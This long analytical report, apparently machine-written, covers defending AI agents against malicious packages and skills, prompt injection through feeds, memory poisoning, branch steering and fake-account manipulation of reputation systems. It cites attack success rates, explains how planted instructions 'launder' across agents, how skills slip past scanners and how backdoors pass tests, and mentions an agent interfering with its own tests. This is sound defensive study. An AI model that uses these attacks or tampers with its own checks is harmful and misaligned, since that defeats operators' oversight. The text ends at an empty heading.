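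npm has since added a person to the process. Under staged publishing, available since May 2026, an automated system can only submit a release, and a maintainer must approve it with a second proof of identity. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers can now approve a release only after a malware scan has finished. This should stop many worms that spread with stolen credentials. It might not have stopped the axios attackers, who controlled the maintainer's own computer. It is also optional, and npm still accepts older kinds of credentials unless the maintainer turns them off.

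### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and is most useful after an incident. When news of the MemTensor compromise came out, an operator with complete lists could have searched them for the affected versions in minutes. The list doesn't show whether a component is safe, and it may be wrong. Participants at the government meeting complained that different tools still produce different lists for the same software.

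Skills are harder to inventory than packages because their authors often mention dependencies only in prose. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 1.43 million skills from public GitHub repositories and found that 36.6% depended on at least one package, outside service or other skill, but only 1.4% had a field for declaring dependencies. Names didn't reliably identify skills either, since 58.7% of the skills shared a name with at least one other.

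The researchers built a tool that reads the whole skill, including its prose and scripts, and then follows each dependency to the next. They tested it on 500 skills that two people had labelled by hand. It scored 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false dependencies, while five ordinary tools scored between 0.18 and 0.25. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ordinary tools detect only packages. On packages alone, they scored 0.40 to 0.58, compared with the new tool's 0.93.

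Following the dependencies matters because skills often use other skills. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 declared no packages itself but brought in 1,754 through the three other skills it used. Of the skills that involved axios, 98% did so only through something else they used, so a person who read only the skill itself would have found no mention of axios.

Jia and colleagues also searched for skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious. They linked 194 skills to these reports, 26 of them only through dependencies. Copies of one malicious skill were still available in another author's repository, where skills from the same collection could load them. Removing an item from a registry doesn't remove its copies, but a good component list can help defenders find them.

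Such a list would still be incomplete for an agent that reads feeds. It could include the website that AIR's test skill relied on, but not the site's future content or the posts the agent would read.

### Pinning

As the two LiteLLM attacks showed, pinning prevents surprise updates but gives no protection if the chosen version is already bad.

Operators may also have trouble pinning a skill. Only about 20% of the skills that Jia and colleagues collected had a version number. An operator can record the file's fingerprint instead, but the skill may load other skills that change. Among skills with dependencies, 30.4% were connected to a group whose members refer to one another in a circle. One such group contained 140 skills about keeping Bitcoin safe. An operator would have to pin the whole group to be sure that one skill keeps behaving the same way.

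Copying a skill into a project effectively pins it to one version, and many people share skills this way. But the copy often loses the record of its original repository and version, so its users may never hear about a fix or a warning. Jia and colleagues recommend that developers keep a file listing the exact version and source of everything a skill uses, as software projects commonly do.

An operator can't keep a feed pinned, because the agent reads it for new items, but could pin some of what the agent fetches. A saved copy of the setup page that AIR's skill linked to would have kept the harmless instructions, and a change in the page's fingerprint could have prompted a new review. Pinning works for pages that should rarely change. On a busy discussion thread, the fingerprint would change with every comment, and the operator would soon stop checking the changes.

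### A seven-day wait

Malicious releases often do most of their damage in the first few hours, so some tools now wait before they accept an update. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, has by default waited at least three days before proposing a new version. Participants at the government meeting described delays of one day to several weeks.

Whether a seven-day wait would have helped depends on when somebody discovered the problem.

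| Case | Malicious release | Discovery | Time between | Would seven days have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 24 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | 34 days | No |
| MemTensor | 23 September 2026 | By 26 September 2026 | Three days at most | Probably |
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | 13 December 2020 | Over eight months | No |
| AIR's test skill | The skill never changed | AIR revealed it on 22 June 2026 | No outside discovery | No |

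XZ 5.6.1 was released on 9 March. Someone who skipped 5.6.0 and waited a week before installing 5.6.1 would still have installed the backdoor 13 days before its disclosure.

Waiting seven days before installing would probably have protected an agent from the malicious MemTensor npm versions, but the wait itself doesn't remove them. If they had still been available after a week, an agent that then installed them without checking for warnings would have been no safer.

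A waiting rule counts from the release of a skill, but in its experiment AIR changed a web page after people had already installed the skill. The rule would have had to cover the page as well.

Waiting seven days before installing new versions would have worked much better against the attacks on axios, LiteLLM and Cline, whose malicious versions were available for only hours. Attackers who try to steal as many passwords as possible in one night tend to be noticed quickly, but a quiet attack on a few chosen targets can go unnoticed for longer than any practical wait.

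Waiting is costly when the update fixes a security hole. Let *m* be the chance that an update is malicious, *F*(*w*) the chance that someone exposes and removes a malicious release within *w* days, and *v* the daily chance that an attacker exploits the hole while it remains open. If both kinds of attack would do equal damage, waiting is worthwhile roughly when

*m* × *F*(*w*) > *v* × *w*

An ordinary update fixes no security hole, so *v* is zero and even a small *m* justifies some delay. For a security fix, suppose *m* is one in 10,000, *F*(7) is 80% and *v* is one in 1,000. The left side is then 0.00008 and the right side 0.007, so waiting a week would be nearly 90 times as dangerous as updating at once. These numbers are only illustrative, but attackers exploit known holes quickly. They began using Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library, soon after its disclosure in 2021, and continued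 for years.

Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately. The exemption has to depend on an independent notice that the old version is unsafe. If a publisher's own claim of urgency were enough, an attacker could get a malicious release exempted by calling it urgent. One of the unknown accounts that supported the XZ update used a claim of urgency to press Debian to accept it.

Waiting also relies on other people to find the problem, as Freund did with XZ and ordinary users did with axios. If everyone waited seven days, attacks that only users notice would be found seven days later, and the wait would protect nobody from them. Security companies that examine new packages without using them would still find some attacks during the week, as they did with Karli's PyPI packages.

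Waiting is less promising for the content of feeds than for software packages. Many companies compete to find malware in new packages, but few people examine every new dataset or bug report for false statements. A week-old post may have critical replies that an agent could read before it acts, but it may instead have had no careful readers.

### What the scanners catch

Scanners check the contents of a package or skill for signs that it is malicious. Some apply fixed rules, and others use a language model to judge the contents. Tests of these scanners in 2026 gave very different results.

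*MaliciousSkillBench (2026)* tested existing scanners on skills already labelled as malicious or harmless. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then compared the reviews with those verdicts. Alfred and Bob, who run a group of agents at Workloft, a small company, planted ten malicious skills of their own and scanned 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files they considered harmless.

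| Test | Scanner | Bad items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco's, local version | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub's language model | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub's fixed rules | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| Xiong and Zhang | VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% |
| Alfred and Bob | NVIDIA's SkillSpector, rules only | 9 of 10 | 41 of 107 |

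The rows aren't directly comparable. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers marked any skill with a definite concern about privacy, money or similar matters, so many of the marked skills are careless rather than malicious. Their rates also apply to a small group of skills whose files hadn't changed since March, not to the whole registry. Alfred and Bob wrote their own test cases. Their sample was also small, and nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%.

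Within each test, the scanner that caught the most malicious skills also raised the most false alarms. Because most skills are harmless, false alarms can far outnumber correct alerts. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 1% are malicious. At the rates in the table, SkillFortify would catch about 55 of the 100 malicious skills and flag about 4,170 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in 76 would be correct. Cisco's scanner would raise about 40 false alarms but miss 93 or 94 of the malicious skills.

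Alfred and Bob had a similar experience. They read all 276 serious alerts that SkillSpector gave about the 107 items, and none pointed to anything malicious. Seven accurately described risky habits, such as an old skill reading a password file directly, and the other 269 were false. Some of the false alerts were about security tools that contained examples of the attacks they were meant to block. Alfred and Bob had already set aside another 5,174 alerts from a single rule without reviewing them.

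How an operator acts on the alerts also matters. Alfred and Bob blocked any skill with at least one serious alert. SkillSpector's default, which combines the alerts into a score, would have let through four of the ten planted skills. But their stricter rule also blocks 38% of the harmless items.

Using several scanners doesn't solve the problem, because they seldom agree. *ClawHub Security Signals (2026)* found that 35,600 of 67,453 skills had a warning from at least one of three scanners, and that 81.9% of these had a warning from only one. An operator who rejected every skill with a warning would lose more than half the registry, while rejecting only those that all three scanners flagged would remove 0.7%. *Context Matters (2026)* also found low agreement among scanners on ClawHub and skills.sh. Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers in Xiong and Zhang's test found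 a definite concern in an estimated 24%.

A language model can judge the purpose of a skill better than a fixed rule can, and it could also sort alerts for a busy operator. Yang and colleagues point out that a guard model has to read the same outside text as the agent it protects, so the text may mislead both. All these scanners examine files, which is how AIR's skill got past several of them. No scanner in these tests checked whether a dataset or a bug report was true.

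Enyedi proposes requiring agents to choose from repositories of components that human experts have reviewed and certified. Nobody has yet tested this at the scale of a skill registry. ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days, gaining about 350 skills a day. At half an hour per skill, reviewing the new arrivals alone would take about 22 people working eight hours every day.

Alfred and Bob treat a blocked skill as a request for human review. That suits a company with 107 items and two attentive people. An agent that finds and installs skills overnight would have to stop for about four in ten harmless ones until someone was available to review them. An operator who wanted the work finished by morning would be tempted to turn the scanner off.

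## Can an agent be built so that outside content has less power over it?

A feed-driven agent has to read bug reports from strangers, and a scanner can't determine whether a report is genuine. Developers can train the model to ignore commands in outside text, or filter the text before the model reads it. They can also assume that the model will sometimes obey such a command, and design the surrounding software to limit the harm.

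### Training and filtering against planted commands

Training can teach a model to prioritize its operator's instructions over any text it finds while working. Filters work without changing the model, either by removing suspicious passages before it reads them or by marking outside text, as yoyo's boundary markers do. Laboratories publish safety test results in documents called system cards, which accompany new models and include how often attacks still succeed.

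Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. People first looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. The benchmark reuses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked well across different models.

| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
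|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison, and its own model did best. But it tested Claude without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may have included some, so that part of the set-up didn't favour Claude.

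OpenAI's own tests ranked its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna when the attack came through outside content. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of attacks used. Sol failed on only about 0.05% of attacks that came directly through chat, but an agent that chooses its work from feeds mostly faces attacks through outside content.

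An attack's chance of success also depends on the agent's job. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

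Attackers beat every model in Gray Swan's public competition at least once. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack each agent without its user noticing. The competition paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the contest wasn't wholly independent of the industry. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who study a defence and adapt to it can defeat many published filters.

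### A low rate over thousands of items

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items a month and one in 100 contains an attack. If each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds in a month is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The chance of at least one successful attack over a year is 91%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1%, it is 96% in the first month. The share of malicious items used here is invented, and most real attacks are probably weaker than the ones Gray Swan selected.

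The independence assumption is also wrong. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If successes had been independent and equally likely everywhere, about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 13 did. Some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. An operator whose setup resembles a hard scenario is therefore safer than the formula suggests, but the same trick may work repeatedly on a setup that resembles an easy one. Many agents also run on the same model, so a post that fools one may fool many others on the same day.

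Anthropic's attacker had also trained on these 40 scenarios, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. Adding a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced successful attempts to 0.18% and vulnerable scenarios to four. That is a large improvement, but an agent that can publish software would still need other protection for the remaining cases.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

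Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It develops a two-model design that Willison, who later wrote about Moltbook, had proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of Monday's meeting and email a summary to a colleague:

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result to the colleague. It never sees the notes themselves.
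2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program.
3. For the summary, the interpreter gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter tags the answer with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policies. It might refuse to email private notes to somebody who has no right to read them.

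If the notes contain a planted request to send them to a stranger, the request may cause the second model to write a strange summary. But the program still sends only one email, to the colleague.

Control-flow integrity guarantees that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one. The tags and policies protect the data separately, because an attacker might otherwise influence the contents of an email that the plan allows.

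"Other trusted information" includes the tool descriptions. An agent that installs skills from a public registry might therefore give its planning model a stranger's text, which CaMeL would treat as safe. CaMeL also wouldn't have helped Moltbook's agents much, since their owners had told them to trust the remote file.

### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks, and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

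GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 AgentDojo attacks even without CaMeL. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts. AgentDojo's attacks are therefore probably a weak test of current models. CaMeL's guarantee is more valuable than its AgentDojo score because the guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the benchmark includes.

CaMeL also stops agents from finishing some legitimate work. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format. An ordinary agent can change its plan in response to a surprising result, which makes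 it more useful but also means that outside content can influence what it does next.

The attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had the information summarised, and passed the summary to a third agent to send to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents handled it as data, but the third received the summary as part of its own user's request. Its planning model read the instruction and added an email to an outsider.

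Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users might ask for, any system of two or more such agents has the flaw if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in the tests. It lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point with the two strongest models.

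These experiments ran without any data policies, so they tested only the plan. Other work has found weaknesses in the policies and tags. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for considering only one moment at a time, and proposes rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after something else. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags which follow data but not the plan's decisions are insufficient for some plans. For example, a plan might send "yes" or "no" depending on a private note. Neither word comes from the note, so neither would carry its tag, but the recipient would still learn something about the note.

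### The Rule of Two and a birdwatching agent

CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild the agent, whereas an operator can apply Meta's Rule of Two just by deciding what to connect. Meta published the rule in October 2025. It allows an agent at most two of these in one session:

- content that outsiders may have written
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world

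If a job needs all three, a person should supervise it, for instance by approving each action. The rule makes sense because theft by prompt injection typically needs a text to start it, something worth stealing and a way to send it out.

A birdwatching club might have an agent that reads sightings on a public forum every morning and posts a summary on the club's website. Because the agent reads outsiders' text and can publish, the club should not give it access to the membership list. A malicious post could then spoil the summary but couldn't leak anyone's address. If the club later wanted the agent to email members when their favourite birds are sighted, the agent would need to read outsiders' text, use the membership list and send messages. A volunteer could approve the emails, or an ordinary program could match the species names against members' lists and send a fixed notice.

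Least privilege is an older security principle that gives each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. The club's agent needs to read the forum and add one post a day, so under this principle it wouldn't get a password that can delete the website. LiteLLM broke the principle by giving its experimental agent platform a credential with more permissions than it needed.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permission checks on the assumption that an attacker already controls the model, so a good result can't come from the model's own resistance to attack. The study also compares runs in which the system denies every action that needs approval with runs in which a simulated person can approve such actions. An agent that works overnight is like the first set of runs unless someone is available to approve its actions.

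Permissions are often too coarse to separate good uses from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that allows email also allows emails containing stolen data, and recommends combining sandboxes with checks on where data came from.

The Rule of Two also applies to one session at a time. An agent could read the forum on Monday, save some notes, and handle members' addresses on Tuesday with the forum disconnected. It would follow the rule on both days, but Monday's posts could still influence Tuesday's emails through the saved notes.

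### Memory entries with a family tree

An operator can reduce this risk by recording where each memory came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores the writer of each entry, a trust level, and the earlier entries that influenced it, each with a weight from 0 to 1 for the strength of its influence. A digital signature protects each entry. A log keeps the record of every entry even after someone deletes it, so nobody can rewrite the history without detection.

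The trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, so a higher number is worse. A new entry *c* gets its level from the earlier entries *p* that influenced it:

trust(*c*) = max over *p* of **1**[*w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*] × trust(*p*)

The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the weight *w* is above the threshold *τ*, and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore takes the worst level among its strong influences, and anything derived from it can inherit that level.

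In the case of the agent that misread a library's closing time, the first note came from an outside web page, so it has level 3. The note about the Tuesday book club inherits that level, and so does the note that moved the choir rehearsal. When the agent wants to email the singers, a gate can trace the new date to an unverified page. Depending on the operator's settings, the gate then blocks the email, prompts the owner, retries without the untrusted notes or looks for a trusted source for the same detail. The agent may still recall the notes for harmless purposes. A signature alone wouldn't have helped, because the agent did write the book club note.

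Choosing the weights is difficult. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had in front of it. This never loses track of a source, but it would soon mark most of a feed-reading agent's memory as untrusted. A second model can estimate the weights more finely, but its estimates may shrink at each step along a chain. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower, the fifth is 0.22, and with a threshold of 0.3 the warning would disappear at that step. An entry with no strong influences counts as trusted by default, so an attacker could also remove the warning by getting the second model to give low weights.

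In scripted tests of three kinds of memory attack, MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped one. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking attacks on a real model in a deliberately vulnerable set-up. All six succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it, but six attacks are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 46% with MemLineage in place. They assume the attacker knows the design, but leave to future work any tests against an attacker who probes the system and adapts.

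Evidence on other memory defences is also thin. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. AgentCanary, used for the experiments in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes poisoned memories. But each test starts with the false entry already in place, so it can't measure how well a defence keeps such entries out. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) collected 660 published pairings of an attack with a safeguard and found that researchers had directly assessed only 278 of them.

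A person or a second model can review entries before the agent keeps them. Like summarising, review should work better against commands than against false facts. An operator could treat a new fact as provisional until an unrelated source confirms it, though the agent would then learn more slowly.

Expiry dates limit how long an unnoticed error can last, but only if derived notes inherit them. Otherwise the library note might expire after a month while the book club note, written later, repeats the mistake with a new expiry date.

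Rollback returns the memory to an earlier state once someone finds a problem. The operator may have to discard everything added since the bad entry, including useful work, unless the system records which entries influenced which. With that record, they can remove only the bad entry and the later ones it influenced. Neither method can recall an email the agent has already sent, so someone would still have to write to the singers to correct the date.

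### What passing the tests proves about a change

A self-modifying agent needs a way to decide which changes to keep, and yoyo's checks include running its tests. A passing test shows that the changed program gave the expected result for the input it tested, which is good evidence that the change didn't accidentally break an existing function.

Passing the tests is weak evidence against deliberate sabotage. Suppose a change contains a backdoor that activates on one input in 100,000. Even if yoyo's 3,800 tests were a random sample of all the inputs it might receive, they would have only a 3.7% chance of triggering the backdoor. An attacker who reads the public tests could reduce that chance to zero. The planted rules in Lin and colleagues' experiments on skills passed SkillOpt's test gate in much the same way.

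Ruan and colleagues come closer to a fair test of self-modification. In their system, HARD, a model reads records of attacks that got through and rewrites the agent's defences, changing as little as it can. They measure the result on separate tests, so HARD can't do well by memorising the cases it learned from. Against agents using HARD, prompt injection through outside content succeeded 1.0% of the time and memory poisoning 6.7%. With hand-written defences, attacks succeeded 13% to 66% of the time across the four kinds tested. The agents using HARD still completed 91.9% to 95.0% of harmless tasks.

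The separate tests still come largely from the same benchmark as the lessons. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail. They also assume that attackers can't alter the defences, but the model that rewrites the defences has to read failure records containing attackers' text. The published results don't cover attackers who tailor their text to that model.

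Tests are also of little use if the agent can interfere with them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. An operator can keep the tests and permission settings where the agent has no write access. The operator can also have ordinary software compare a program's permissions before and after each change, and have it ask a person to review any change that adds network access or a new credential.

### An approved plan on a stranger's subject

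CaMeL works best when the user knows in advance what they want done. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a basic difficulty with jobs in which untrusted data specify the actions. Feed-driven agents do such jobs all the time, because their operators have asked them to find worthwhile work in the feed.

A planning model could write a plan that reads the open issues, picks the most important and fixes it. The plan would still guarantee that no issue could add an unauthorised step, but the issues' text would influence which one the agent fixed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* uses the term branch steering for attacks that manipulate what an agent observes so that it takes a harmful branch of an approved plan. Here the branch needn't be harmful, because the operator wanted the agent to be able to fix any of the issues.

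Suppose the owner of a guesthouse beside a marsh posts accurate sightings from the marsh on a forum every day. The birdwatching club's agent reads them, its summaries begin to lead with the marsh, and club members start booking weekends at the guesthouse. The agent has no private data to leak and uses only its permission to post. Its memory correctly lists the forum as the source of every sighting. A gate on sensitive actions doesn't block the summaries, because writing them is the agent's job.

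## Can the choice of what to work on be protected?

The guesthouse owner who influences the birdwatching club's agent uses one account and posts only the truth. The owner could also open fifty accounts and have all of them report birds from the marsh. To protect the agent's choice of subject, an operator has to stop anyone from being counted more than once and limit how far any one person can shift the agent's attention. Computer scientists have worked on false identities for more than twenty years, mostly in file-sharing networks and online markets, but they have paid much less attention to real people with a private interest.

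### Why fake accounts get in

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, published in 2002, showed how little a computer can learn about who is behind a distant account. If no trusted authority vouches for identities, a system can test newcomers itself, for example by giving each one a puzzle that takes a computer some time. It can also accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. Douceur proved that both methods have limits:

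- An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as *ρ* participants.
- If the system doesn't test everyone at the same moment, one attacker can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same resources for each.
- If newcomers need *q* members to vouch for them, *q* colluding attackers can let in as many fakes as they like.
- If members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can create about one identity for every *q* honest members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, that makes 100.

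Douceur concluded that no large network could realistically meet the conditions for keeping out fake identities without a central authority. GitHub has a central authority, the company itself, but it requires little more than an email address to open an account. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification can eliminate the problem only if the authority ensures that each person has exactly one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks.

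### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a large class of rankings can't ignore fake identities once they get in.

Their theorem concerns a fixed graph with an arrow from each account to the accounts it trusts. A reputation rule uses this graph to score the accounts. The rule is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on the accounts' names. It is sybilproof if no account can catch up with a higher-ranked one by adding fake accounts. They prove that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, except useless ones such as giving every account the same score. Loiseau (2016) adds, in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, that this holds even if the attacker can create only one fake account.

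The idea of the proof is to copy the whole graph. Suppose Dora is the most trusted of 30 members of a gardening forum, and Ed is near the bottom. Ed opens 30 new accounts and gives them the same arrows among themselves as the real members have. The graph now has two identical halves, one with Dora and one with a fake Dora. A symmetric rule treats the halves alike, so it must give both Doras the same score. Ed now controls an account that ranks as high as Dora's, although no real member trusts it.

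Counting votes is a symmetric rule, so the theorem applies to the thumbs-up votes that help pick yoyo's tasks. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use information from outside the graph, such as a payment or an identity check. Sponsorship gives yoyo some protection against fake accounts because each sponsor has to pay, but it also lets people buy influence openly.

### Starting from trusted accounts

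A rule can also escape the theorem by treating some accounts differently from the start. EigenTrust does this for file-sharing networks. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, calculate everyone's score by repeating one step until the scores settle:

**t**ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ**t**ₖ + *a***p**

Here **t** is the list of scores, and *C* records how each member divides its trust among the others. In the list **p**, a few pre-trusted members share a fixed portion *a* of the total, and everyone else has zero. A member's score equals the share of time a visitor would spend there if they wandered from member to member along the arrows and, with probability *a* at each step, jumped back to a pre-trusted member.

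Ed's copied forum now scores zero. It has no pre-trusted members and no real member trusts anyone in it, so the visitor never arrives.

But fake accounts can still multiply trust that an attacker has already earned. Suppose Ed has some real trust, trusts only his fakes, and has them all trust him back. A visitor who reaches Ed goes to a fake and then returns to Ed, unless a jump comes first. If *a* is 0.15, the visitor completes each round trip with probability 0.85², or about 0.72, and so visits Ed an average of 1 / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 3.6 times before jumping, instead of once. This fits the three- to fourfold gain that *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) gives for PageRank, a similar method that Google originally used to rank web pages.

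Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, simulated the attack on EigenTrust and found that 50 fake accounts more than doubled an attacker's score. Traupman argues that EigenTrust is symmetric because it uses the same trusted list for everyone, but it isn't symmetric under the definition above, because the list names particular accounts. A rule can therefore fall outside the theorem and still not be sybilproof.

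Hopcroft and Sheldon close this loophole by scoring an account on the probability that the visitor reaches it before the first jump. Return visits don't count, so Ed's loop gains him nothing. If every walk starts from a fixed set of trusted accounts, fake accounts can't raise the score. Ed can still lower other people's scores by withdrawing his trust from them, but not enough to overtake anyone whose score is at least twice his.

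The main drawback of these methods is that they depend on the trusted list. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members essential, warn against including anyone from a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In Traupman's simulations, fake accounts created by someone on the trusted list had on average nine times the reputation of those created by anyone else. An attacker may therefore gain more by stealing one trusted account, as the axios attackers did, than by creating thousands of fake ones.

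Making a reputation system harder to manipulate can also make it less accurate. Tang (2008) found in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* that rules that are harder to manipulate tend to use less of the available information. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe in *MeritRank* a trade-off between resisting fake identities, working without a trusted party and suiting many purposes.

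All these rules measure how much others trust an account, regardless of its owner's intentions. Jia Tan would have scored well because Lasse Collin really did trust the account.

### Approved sources

An operator can apply the theory by letting an agent take work only from approved accounts, or from accounts that the approved ones trust. This keeps out strangers with fake identities. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, only about 10% of downloads were bad even when malicious members acting separately made up as much as 70% of the network, and most of the bad downloads came from honest members by mistake.

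A strict list of approved users hurts newcomers, who start with no reputation. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites earlier work showing that when identities are easy to create, a community has to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. For yoyo, a strict list would exclude most of the users whose requests it was built to take. It also wouldn't guard against the private interests of the people on it, who might well include the guesthouse owner.

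### Agreement between independent sources

An agent could wait to start a task until several sources support it. If each of three sources has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that all three are is about one in 8,000. If one person controls all three, the chance stays at 5%. Debian received several messages supporting the backdoored XZ update, but one operator may have sent them all.

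Independence is easier to judge when the sources normally disagree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, favours notes that users with different viewpoints all rate as helpful. Prost proposes combining several signals and scoring each account by its weakest signal, so that an attacker has to fake all of them. In simulations, networks of fake identities and floods of generated papers lost rank under this rule unless they were small. The rule also made honest accounts' ranks a less accurate guide to their quality. Prost used synthetic data and hasn't built the system, so it is unknown how well it would work with real contributors.

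The larger drawback is delay, which affects some of the most valuable posts. Each working alone, Ayrton Sparling reported the strange dependency in event-stream and Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor. An agent that required three independent reports would have ignored both findings at first. An operator could let a single report trigger an investigation but require agreement among reports before the agent changes its code or its long-term plans.

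### Random selection

If chance plays a part in choosing tasks, an attacker who reaches the top of a ranking can't be sure of being picked. Kamvar and colleagues tested this with honest members only. When users always downloaded from the member with the highest score, one member was on course to supply nearly every file it had, and early luck determined which member that was in each run. When users chose at random in proportion to the scores, the busiest member supplied only 8% of downloads. In their tests with malicious members, random choice suppressed bad files as well as always choosing the highest score did.

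They also reserved a 10% chance for members with no reputation, so that newcomers could earn some. yoyo's random draw has a similar purpose.

Random selection does little to stop an attacker who waits or files many requests. An issue in yoyo's draw had a one in ten chance per session, so at three sessions a day it had an 89% chance of being selected within a week if it stayed in the draw. If users file 40 genuine requests and an attacker files 60, a draw that treats all requests equally picks one of the attacker's 60% of the time. Drawing among accounts instead of requests would stop one account from flooding the draw, but the attacker could open more accounts. Randomness also makes the agent spend some time on less useful work.

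### A limit on any one source's share

Capping each contributor's share of a summary is the most direct defense against the guesthouse owner. If no contributor could supply more than a fifth of the sightings, the marsh could lead the summary only when other people had seen birds there too. The cap doesn't require anyone to prove bad intent, but it discards good information when one honest birdwatcher is more active than the rest.

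An attacker can get around a cap on votes per account by creating fake accounts, so the cap has to apply to something harder to copy. Some vote-counting systems limit the votes from a group of accounts by the number of trust links into the group from honest users, so adding fake accounts to the group doesn't raise the limit.

Tasks chosen within a limit also add up over time. If an agent completes three tasks a day, someone who stays just below a 10% limit would still choose about 110 tasks in a year, and all of them could serve the same purpose. An operator would need to count tasks by subject or by who benefits, as well as by account. No published experiment seems to have tested such limits on a feed-driven agent.

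### Human approval of new goals

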